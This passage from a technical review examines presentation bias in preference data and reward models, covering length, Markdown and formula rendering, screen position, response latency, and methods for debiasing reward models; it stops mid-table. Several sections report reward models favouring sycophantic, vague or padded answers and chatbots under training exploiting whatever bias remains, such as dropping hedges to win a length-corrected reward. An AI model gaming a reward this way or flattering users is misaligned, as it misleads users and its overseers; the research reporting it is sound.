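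Length was strongly associated with votes. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. (The figures don't add up to 100 because users could declare a tie.) These are raw win rates, so they also reflect which models tend to write long answers. When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, fell from 1st place to 4th.

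### Raw or rendered Markdown

Scale AI's application renders Markdown, but the answers it received from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini through the API often had none. Scale AI showed those answers as they arrived instead of instructing the models to use Markdown. Both models tended to rank low, which Scale AI considers consistent with users' strong preference for well-formatted answers. When Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone, o3 rose from 9th place to 5th, and o4-mini stayed 12th with a higher score. When it also controlled for length and loading time, o3 returned to 9th.

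The control subtracts Markdown's average advantage across all models, so it can't show how o3's own answers would have done with headings and lists. Scale AI could find out by entering o3 twice, once with an instruction to use Markdown and once without, and comparing the results.

Rendering can also damage plain text. Standard Markdown treats a single line break as a space, so a poem or a postal address may collapse into one paragraph. An interface that shows raw Markdown, by contrast, turns a table into rows of vertical bars and dashes. Both faults affect particular kinds of answers, so they are easier to find in win rates broken down by format than in overall win rates. If answers with tables start losing more often on the day of a software update, the renderer is the first thing to check.

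### Formulas that display for only one model

A formula in LaTeX needs marks around it so that the interface knows where to begin and stop typesetting. Models use different marks. Here are two versions of the same sentence, the first from model A and the second from model B:

```
The solutions are $x = \frac{3 \pm 1}{2}$.

The solutions are \(x = \frac{3 \pm 1}{2}\).
```

Suppose the interface recognizes only dollar signs. Raters see a properly typeset fraction in A's answer. In B's answer they see the source code, without even the backslashes before the parentheses, because Markdown removes those:

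```
The solutions are (x = \frac{3 \pm 1}{2}).
```

The mathematics is the same, but B's answer looks broken. Suppose the project has 2,000 decisive votes between A and B, and A has won 54 percent of them, a lead of about 28 points on an arena's scale. The result looks normal until someone splits the votes by whether the answers contain formulas. To keep the example simple, either both answers in a pair contain formulas or neither does.

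| Answers in the pair | Votes | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No formulas | 1,600 | 50% |
| Formulas | 400 | 70% |
| – B used dollar signs | 100 | 52% |
| – B used backslashes and parentheses | 300 | 76% |

The first split shows that A's whole lead comes from answers with formulas. The second makes it less likely that A leads because it is better at mathematics, since A has almost no advantage when B's formulas display correctly. The rates are uncertain with so few votes, but their 95 percent intervals (42 to 62 percent and 71 to 81 percent) don't overlap.

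B might still use parentheses mainly on harder questions, where A really is better. To rule this out, the project can repair the renderer and show the same stored answers to new raters. If A's lead disappears, the display caused it. Controls for length and Markdown would not have removed the lead, because the two sentences have almost the same number of tokens and no Markdown.

The script that looks for formulas has to search the models' raw output for every kind of formula markup, because a search of the finished page for typeset formulas would miss the ones that failed to render.

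### Code as text or as a running program

Code also needs to be displayed correctly, but the bigger choice is whether to run it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) runs the code in each answer and lets voters try the result. In one example, two models wrote a photo gallery website. Both answers looked reasonable as code, but only one produced a gallery that worked well.

Running the code exposes such failures, but it also makes the vote depend on the software that runs the code. A correct program shows an error message if a library it needs is missing. A project can look for this problem by comparing each model's win rate across environments and checking the error logs where the rate drops. Zhuo and colleagues ranked ten models using all the votes, then only votes in which both programs ran in the same environment, then only votes in which both used the same programming language.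 OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini led all three rankings.

They also found that most LLM judges agreed with the voters more often when given the results of running the code, such as screenshots. The voters had seen those results too, so this doesn't show that running code makes people's votes more accurate.

### Column width and scrolling

A 400-word answer has roughly 2,400 characters. It takes up about 30 lines in a column 80 characters wide and about 60 in one 40 characters wide. If the window shows 35 lines, a rater sees the whole answer in the wide column and a little more than half of it in the narrow one. Narrow columns also squeeze tables and break lines of code.

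A rater who doesn't scroll may rate an answer higher because they take the hidden text as a sign of thoroughness, or lower because they miss the sentence that answers the question.

There is little evidence on how screen layout affects raters. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) repeats guidance that people become less attentive and more frustrated when they have to scroll to content that could have fitted on the screen, but this is not an experimental result. *Closing the Knowledge Gap in Designing Data Annotation Interfaces* (2024) compared three layouts for labeling tweets. Average accuracy was between 54 and 57 percent, with no significant differences between layouts, but labeling 40 tweets took about 17 minutes in the fastest layout and 25 in the slowest. Tweets are too short to test the effect of scrolling, but the result suggests that measuring accuracy alone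 can miss how much work a layout demands.

A project can record each rater's window size and how far they scrolled in each answer. If long answers win more often in narrow windows than in wide ones, the cause may be the width or a difference between people who rate on phones and people who rate on laptops. Randomly assigning a column width to raters on large screens would test the effect of width alone.

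### Position on the screen

The largest position effect here comes from a code editor. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two suggested continuations of their code, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top one, and Shift-Tab the bottom one. Programmers accepted the top suggestion 86 percent of the time.

The median programmer took 6 seconds to accept the top suggestion, which is too long for a reflex, so the easier keystroke probably doesn't explain the choice. Choosing the bottom one took 9 seconds, and longer when the two suggestions were similar. Similarity made no such difference for the top one. This suggests that many people read the top suggestion, found it good enough and never compared it with the other.

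Chi and colleagues randomized the order, so no model benefited from being on top more often. But randomizing doesn't restore the information lost when people don't compare the suggestions. Suppose model A would beat model B 60 percent of the time without a position effect, and that the top one of two equally good suggestions wins 86 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then implies that A wins 90 percent of the time on top and 20 percent below. A's average is 55 percent, so the gap between the models looks half as large as it is. Including position in the statistical model, as Scale AI does, corrects this.

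*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) used the Copilot Arena data but kept only votes for the second suggestion, because those voters had probably looked at both suggestions. Using the same filter to rank models would introduce a new distortion. In the example, A wins from the bottom position about twice as often as B does (20 percent versus 10), so the filter would make A appear to win 67 percent of the time instead of 60.

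Other projects have found much smaller effects. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favored what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators also more often gave the second response the higher helpfulness score, which fits the stronger-model explanation. But they scored the responses in the same task, so position could have influenced the scores too.

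Repeating some pairs with the sides swapped shows whether an answer's position affects the verdict. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, repeated 10 percent of its comparisons this way. Human raters and the LLM judge each gave the same verdict after the swap more than 90 percent of the time.

Some LLM judges are less steady. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries and allowed no ties, four judges changed their verdict in 24 to 53 percent of pairs. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), the answer shown first had an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, larger than the typical difference between systems that the evaluation was meant to detect.

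### Streaming and loading time

Many interfaces stream answers, showing the words as the model produces them, so two answers on the same screen may start and finish at different times. Designers tend to worry that people will favor the faster model, and to prevent this Zhuo and colleagues hid both answers until both had finished. Scale AI, which streams answers, found that slower answers won more often, even after it had accounted for length and Markdown.

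Scale AI suggests users don't enjoy waiting but may subconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from 2nd place to 7th.

Scale AI also acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the association. For example, extra time may improve some answers. In Scale AI's data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts, but had little advantage on easier ones. If a model takes longer on the questions where thinking helps most, controlling for loading time can remove credit the model deserves, just as controlling for length can. A slower answer may also hold the rater's attention because its text is still appearing after the other answer has finished.

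An experiment can separate the effect of waiting from the effect of extra thinking by delaying text that the model has already produced. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 240 people who used GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. The first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest followed at the same speed in every group. The model had no extra time to think in the groups that waited longer.

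| Delay before the first word | Thoughtfulness (1–7) | Usefulness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | no significant difference from the other two |

Both longer delays made the answers seem more thoughtful. Delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance or trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31 percent said they thought the AI was thinking or processing, which fits Scale AI's explanation.

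The differences are about a third of a point or less. Each person experienced only one delay, so Tan and colleagues did not test how people compare a fast answer with a slow one. They also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20 percent over the target. That margin was only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, so the remaining groups may have differed in the quality of their internet connections.

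Tan and colleagues' results and the votes for gradually displayed text in *Worth the Wait?* are together good evidence that timing alone can affect how people judge an answer. But we can't tell from them how much of Scale AI's association comes from timing and how much from better answers.

Whether a delay helps or hurts also depends on the setting, since a pause that seems thoughtful in a text chat may be awkward in speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people held spoken conversations with animated characters, and most said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest.

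Delay can also affect whether people vote. Copilot Arena waits for both suggestions before showing either, so the slower model determines the wait. Programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion as the wait grew. To shorten it, Chi and colleagues chose faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Slow models therefore appeared less often, and the votes they did receive still came from people willing to wait.

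To look for a timing effect, a project needs to record when each answer started and finished appearing on the rater's screen. If the slower answer wins more often, the project can replay stored pairs to new raters with randomly assigned delays and compare the win rates.

### The layout of the question

The design of the labeling form can also change which label a rater chooses. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither, and randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. The table shows three of these layouts.

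| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Hate speech for every tweet, then offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for every tweet, then hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common design, produced the fewest labels of both kinds. When people went through all the tweets twice, each label was more common if its question came first, perhaps partly because people were tired on the second pass. As a result, models trained on labels from different designs disagreed about some tweets. An AI labeling form that asks about accuracy, formatting and overall quality could have similar effects, though this experiment didn't test comparisons between answers.

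The options raters can choose from also matter. Wang and colleagues offered three strengths of preference for each response and "neither response is valid", but no tie, because they wanted annotators to look harder for differences. The overall preference was still zero in 22 percent of tasks because the annotators disagreed. Some of that disagreement may have come from annotators who would have chosen a tie. In *PARIKSHA*, people picked a winner in 53 percent of pairs where both answers contained made-up information. Scale AI gives users a "both bad" button for when neither answer is acceptable, but its ranking counts "both bad" and "both good" as ties.

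Showing raters a suggested label has a much larger effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked people to tag quotations from community discussions with themes. Some worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a line of text, as text identified as coming from AI, or as labels already highlighted in the form.

When the five annotators worked without suggestions, a majority of them applied 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, the figure was between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how the interface presented them. All five annotators agreed on 8 percent of the suggested labels when working unaided, and on 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted.

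Schroeder and colleagues found that showing people GPT-4's suggestions didn't save any time, but it made GPT-4 look much more accurate. GPT-4's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The task was subjective, with no agreed correct answers, but many preference labels are subjective too. A rating screen that displays a reward model's score, or preselects the answer an LLM judge prefers, could produce labels that mostly repeat the model's output.

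The suggestions themselves raise agreement among raters, so high agreement would not reveal this problem, but comparison with a group that works without the suggestions would. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* describes such a check. One group of annotators saw the automated scoring system's reasoning, another did not, and senior experts reviewed the cases on which the groups disagreed.

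### One answer at a time or two

A project can also have raters score each answer separately, though most of the evidence favors comparison. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers deliberately produced outputs of different quality. Annotators recovered the intended order better by comparing two outputs than by scoring each against a detailed rubric, and took a median of 1.92 minutes instead of 4.73. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found that people were more consistent when comparing, though not significantly faster. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) estimated that a side-by-side method cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time.

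Comparing responses also reveals smaller differences than scoring them does. When two responses had the same helpfulness score in Wang and colleagues' data, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5 percent of the time.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that rankings sometimes contradicted separate ratings of the same answers. People who rated an answer mostly explained what was good about it, while people who ranked two answers focused on how they differed. Some of those small differences may be matters of presentation. In one case, people comparing two answers rejected one partly for being "a bit unnatural", although the separate raters had given it a high score.

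Results from LLM judges show how large this drawback could be. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that the judges liked but that did not improve the answers. This reversed about 35 percent of the judges' preferences when they compared answers, but only 9 percent when they scored each answer separately. Nobody has shown that people are this much more vulnerable when comparing, but Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers, which could make people more vulnerable too.

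A project can test whether showing answers side by side magnifies the effect of format by having a separate group of raters score a random sample of the answers one at a time. If answers with bold text and lists win most comparisons but score no higher on their own, the side-by-side layout is probably magnifying the effect.

Asking raters for reasons is another way to find out what they are responding to, and it need not take much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers, and 455 seconds, or 9 percent longer, when they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and gave their reasons.

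## Reducing presentation bias in the reward model

After collecting labels, a project can still reduce presentation bias by adding training pairs, changing how the reward model learns, or correcting the finished model's scores. Ignoring even a small bias in the labels is risky, because every later step favors whatever raises the score.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a reward model scores answers as

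reward = quality + 0.174 × formatting,

where quality and formatting are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight matches the Compar:IA votes, in which one standard deviation more bold went with 19 percent higher odds of winning. In this example, formatting adds nothing to quality.

Developers sometimes generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-n sampling. The highest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation between formatting and reward is 0.174 / √(1 + 0.174²), or 0.171, so keeping the best of 16 answers raises average formatting by 0.171 × 1.77 = 0.30 standard deviations. Choosing from more answers raises it further.

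| Answers to choose from | Rise in formatting | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 2.31 |
| 256 | 0.48 | 2.78 |

Quality rises much more than formatting here only because the two vary equally. A language model can usually add bold type more easily than it can improve its accuracy. If quality had a standard deviation of only 0.5 among one model's answers, the best of 16 would have 0.58 standard deviations more formatting than average.

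Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect. It usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. The standard solution, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses in its analysis, multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, this raises average formatting by 0.174/β standard deviations, which is 0.17 when β is 1 and 1.74 when β is 0.1. Real training doesn't reach this solution exactly, but a small coefficient can still cause a large change when the penalty is weak.

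Counting wins can also make a bias look larger than it is. If two answers are equally good but one is a standard deviation ahead on formatting, raters with this bias choose the better-formatted answer 54.3 percent of the time. The reward model scores that answer 0.174 higher every time, so it wins 100 percent of such comparisons. A high win rate in a test of a reward model shows that a bias is consistent, but not that it is large.

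### Format preferences of people, GPT-4 and reward models

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues studied seven patterns: length, bold, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They first counted how often each appeared in preferred and rejected answers, across about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval.

| Share of answers with the pattern | People: preferred | People: rejected | GPT-4: preferred | GPT-4: rejected |
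|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that people and GPT-4 both favored longer answers and the first four patterns in the table, and that GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. They also concluded that only GPT-4 favored links and emoji. Like other vote data, these figures cannot show that the patterns caused the choices.

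A second test held content fixed. For each pattern except length, the researchers took 200 answers that contained it and removed it. They then measured how often GPT-4 and several reward models chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. No people took part in this test. These are the results for GPT-4 and three of the reward models:

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening |
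|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

All four favored bold, but they differed widely on the other patterns. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several known biases, but not format bias. It favored bold less strongly than FsfairX did and lists more strongly, so retraining against some biases can leave others in place or make them worse.

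### From a few hundred pairs to a changed chatbot

Zhang and colleagues tested how little biased data a reward model needs to learn a preference for a format. They removed every answer that used the format from a dataset, then added a small number of answer pairs that differed only in format, always marking the formatted version as preferred.

| Share of biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose lists |
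|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added pairs made up 0.7 percent of the dataset, or a few hundred pairs. Ordinary labels would probably have less influence, because raters disagree and the answers differ in other ways. The rest of this dataset also contained no examples in which the formatted answer lost.

The researchers then used these reward models to select and train chatbots. In best-of-n sampling with the reward model biased toward both patterns, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 percent as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without biased pairs.

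The researchers started the training experiments with a chatbot that rarely used bold. They tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on answers that the reward model labeled as chosen or rejected. In the offline version, the reward model labels one batch of answers before training. The iterative version repeats the labeling and training with new answers from the partly trained chatbot. The researchers also tried PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like iterative DPO, keeps scoring new answers.

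| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Offline and iterative DPO used the same number of reward-model scores, so the repeated cycle seems to have caused the difference. Once a chatbot uses more bold, the next batch contains more answers with bold for the reward model to favor. But some of the growth would probably have happened without the added pairs. For comparison, the researchers tested another group's chatbot, trained from the same starting point with iterative DPO and a different reward model. It used bold in 41.5 percent of its answers.

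### Five exaggerated features

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested whether reward models and people respond the same way to exaggerated features in answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing excessively with the user) and vagueness (touching on many points without going into any of them). For each feature, they compared 100 pairs of answers that a language model had rewritten, with the feature exaggerated in one answer in each pair.

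The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60 percent of cases overall and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent. The features differed a great deal:

- **Structure:** Reward models and people both favored lists, and disagreed on only about 15 percent of pairs.
- **Length:** Reward models chose the longer version 60.1 percent of the time, and people 33.7 percent.
- **Jargon:** Reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, and people 20.9 percent.
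- **Vagueness:** Reward models chose the vaguer version about 61 percent of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** LLM judges chose the more agreeable version 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

Individual people also voted against the majority 14 to 28 percent of the time, depending on the feature. The figure for structure was 19 percent, so the reward models matched the majority on lists at least as well as a typical rater did. The models did much worse on vagueness and jargon.

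Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each feature between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, a slight preference for answers with less of these features, and +0.36 for a reward model, a clear preference for answers with more.

### Why formatting still wins votes

The negative correlation is an average over five features, only one of which is formatting. People in this experiment liked lists, but their dislike of padding, jargon and vagueness made the average negative. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with arena votes, in which longer and more formatted answers tend to win.

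Length had opposite associations in the arena data and the experiment, probably because the extra text was different. A longer answer in an arena often contains more facts. In the experiment, the rewriter was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so most of the extra text was padding. Jargon shows a similar contrast. In 2,500 ordinary training pairs, when only one answer had jargon, people chose that answer 54.4 percent of the time. Technical terms in an ordinary answer may reflect real expertise, which a rewriter can't supply by adding jargon to a finished answer.

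The participants also had to justify each choice in writing, so they may have read more carefully than arena voters do. The experiment can't separate this effect from the difference in content.

A reward model can learn to reward a presentation feature alone, because the feature often occurs with real quality in ordinary training pairs. Adding pairs in which the feature appears without the quality can correct this.

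### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs in three steps:

1. Find a labeled pair in which neither answer has the feature.
2. Have a language model add the feature to the rejected answer.
3. Train the reward model to score the original chosen answer above the altered one.

For example, suppose raters preferred a correct paragraph about storing basil to an incorrect one. In the new pair, the correct paragraph stays the same, but the incorrect one is reformatted as a tidy list. The label should still be right, since the reformatting doesn't make the advice correct.

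The researchers used 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by about 23 and 17 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

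For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and training on the new pairs weakened that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection, although with 100 pairs the change could be due to chance (the 95 percent interval runs from a 5-point fall to a 15-point rise). The method risks overcorrection because the formatted answer is the rejected one in every generated pair, so the model can learn to penalize lists instead of ignoring them.

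Ties are better suited to teaching a model to ignore a feature. If d is the difference between two answers' scores, the loss for a tie can be

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is smallest when d is zero. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds tied pairs made by placing two answers under a prompt that neither of them addresses. If one has bullet points and the other doesn't, the reward model learns that bullets earn nothing when the content is irrelevant. It can still learn from ordinary labels that they help in a relevant answer.

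Deleting every pair that contains a format is simpler, but it discards useful data. Zhang and colleagues lost 57 percent of their data when they deleted pairs containing bold text or lists. The resulting model was nearly neutral on both formats, but it scored 81.4 percent on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 85.1 percent for a model trained on all the data.

### Separating format from quality

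A reward model can instead produce two scores during training, one for quality and one for format. The usual loss applies to their sum, since both may have influenced the rater. An extra term then pushes format into its own score. Zhang and colleagues used

extra loss = |corr(quality score, format count)| − corr(format score, format count),

where the format count is the number of bold phrases or list items in an answer. Minimizing it makes the quality score unrelated to the count and ties the format score closely to it. After training, the developer discards the format score. (The paper names the format score as the one kept, but this appears to be a slip, because a score trained to follow bold could not be neutral about it.)

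When a format such as bold is rare, many training batches contain no examples of it, which makes the correlation unstable. Reordering the data so that answers with bold fall into the same batches largely solved this problem.

| Method | Chose bold | RewardBench chat | RewardBench reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 98.3% | 85.1% |
| Two scores, original order | 56.0% | 84.2% | 81.0% |
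| Two scores, reordered | 54.5% | 98.0% | 88.6% |

Like style control, the method can remove credit for formatting that makes an answer better. *CoLD* (2025) describes a variation that keeps the length score and recombines it with the quality score in proportions that depend on the question. This suits projects where the best answer length varies by question.

Another kind of format bias comes from comparing answers only within the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Wang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when all the answers to a prompt share a template, such as an academic paper, a reward model can attach this constant to the template. An answer written as a paper may then score well even when the user asked for something else. In their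 example, the user asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technology article above an advertisement (−3.01 against −3.15).

Their remedy adds a small layer to predict the average score for each prompt, trains the reward model to keep its scores near that average, and then subtracts the average. With this remedy, the advertisement ranked first, scoring −4.19 against −5.76. The retraining must have caused the change, because the subtraction shifts every answer to a prompt by the same amount. One example is too little to show how reliably the retraining helps.

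### Correcting scores after training

Correcting a finished reward model avoids retraining it. The simplest method subtracts a penalty for length, such as 0.001 points per character. Locally weighted regression instead estimates the typical score of answers of similar length and subtracts that, so it can correct for a curved relationship between length and score.

Other methods change the reward model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing an answer. *One Bias After Another* averages the final activations for verbose and concise versions of correct answers and takes the difference as a direction, p, scaled to length 1. It then removes that direction from each new activation h:

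h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This method narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers, both in the older reward model that favored length and in newer ones that penalized it. It also reduced the penalty for admitting uncertainty. It worked less well on sycophancy, apparently because no single direction captures sycophancy.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) searched for neurons whose activity varied with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the question. They then fixed those neurons, less than 2 percent of the total, at their median values.

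*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It compares 500 answers with and without Markdown and switches off the ten features that respond most consistently to the Markdown. One of the features found was active mainly on the double asterisks around bold text. The method needs no retraining, but it does need a sparse autoencoder already trained for the underlying language model.

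Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, changed only the last layer, which turns the final activation h into a score, w · h + b. Using answers that a language model had lengthened, shortened or otherwise altered, they estimated a direction C for each feature and replaced the weights w with

w′ = w − λ(w · C / C · C)C.

When λ is 1, the score no longer changes along C. Each feature's λ is the value that changed scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out labels by more than a fixed amount. The method then selects, without labels, the features that appear to influence scores in each new dataset.

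### How over-correction shows up

RM-Bench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers in different styles, helps spot over-correction. The right answer has the more elaborate format on its Easy split, the wrong answer does on Hard, and the formats match on Normal. A reward model that ignored format would do about equally well on all three. The table shows Shinoda and colleagues' results for the GRM and FsfairX reward models and Sun and colleagues' results for Tulu.

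| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Tulu, none | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu, its own Markdown features off | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
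| Tulu, another model's features off | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

Local regression made GRM almost neutral, but it over-corrected FsfairX, which became much better at recognizing a right answer when the answer was plain than when it was formatted. FsfairX's average accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent, so the average alone would not have shown this reversal. Some of the original Easy score came from rewarding format, so a drop in that score is not necessarily a fault, but an Easy score below the Hard score suggests over-correction.

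A drop in accuracy on the Normal split is more serious, because format can't help there. Tulu lost 10 points on that split when Sun and colleagues switched off features they had identified in a different reward model. Across six reward models, each with its own features switched off, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and about 1 on Normal. Fixing neurons in FsfairX avoided these losses but hardly changed its format bias.

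Liu and colleagues report larger gains. Their method, in the version that combines several edits, raised average accuracy from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on RM-Bench's Hard split and from 32.8 to 50.8 percent on arena votes in which style and preference conflict. RRM, a retraining method they used for comparison, reached 56.8 and 37.6 percent. But over-correction also raises scores on tests in which the more formatted answer is wrong, as with FsfairX's score of 80.1 percent. Gains on such tests are therefore convincing only alongside results on tests in which the more formatted answer is right.

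Chatbots trained with corrected scores show a similar trade-off. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to choose DPO training data for a Llama chatbot. Correcting FsfairX with a length penalty raised the chatbot's length-controlled win rate from 37.8 to 44.0 percent but lowered its ordinary win rate from 49.7 to 46.9 percent. Correcting it by fixing neurons instead raised both rates, to 39.5 and 51.2 percent respectively. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, so the fall in the ordinary rate may partly reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

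A correction can also make scores look neutral to length overall while introducing a bias within each prompt. Suppose a reward model has no length preference among answers to the same prompt. The factual answers it scores average 50 words and score about 1, while the essays average 500 words and score about 3. Across all answers, the score rises by 2 points over 450 words. Subtracting that trend puts a 600-word essay 0.89 points behind an equally good 400-word essay on the same prompt, so the correction creates a bias against longer answers.

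Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they retested local regression. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers, and in three of those four this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whichever direction that had gone.

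### When one bias replaces another

Removing one bias can lead a chatbot to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each answer's reward per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
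|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. The damage probably occurred because hedges take up words, so a chatbot under pressure to be brief can drop phrases like "I'm not certain, but", and reward models tend to favor confident answers anyway. The experiment used one small chatbot and one reward model, so the size of the loss may differ for others.

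In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), whether answers grew longer or shorter during training depended on how strongly the researchers had corrected the reward for length. A remaining length bias that hardly affects a ranking can still steer a chatbot that trains on the reward for thousands of steps.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out a substitution of this kind. They recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, starting from at least two different language models, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. A project on presentation bias could also count bold phrases, lists and citations.

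Liu and colleagues trained two chatbots with GRPO, one using a reward model before their correction and the other using the same model after it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the chatbots' answers from 1 to 10.

| Chatbot and reward model | Quality | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
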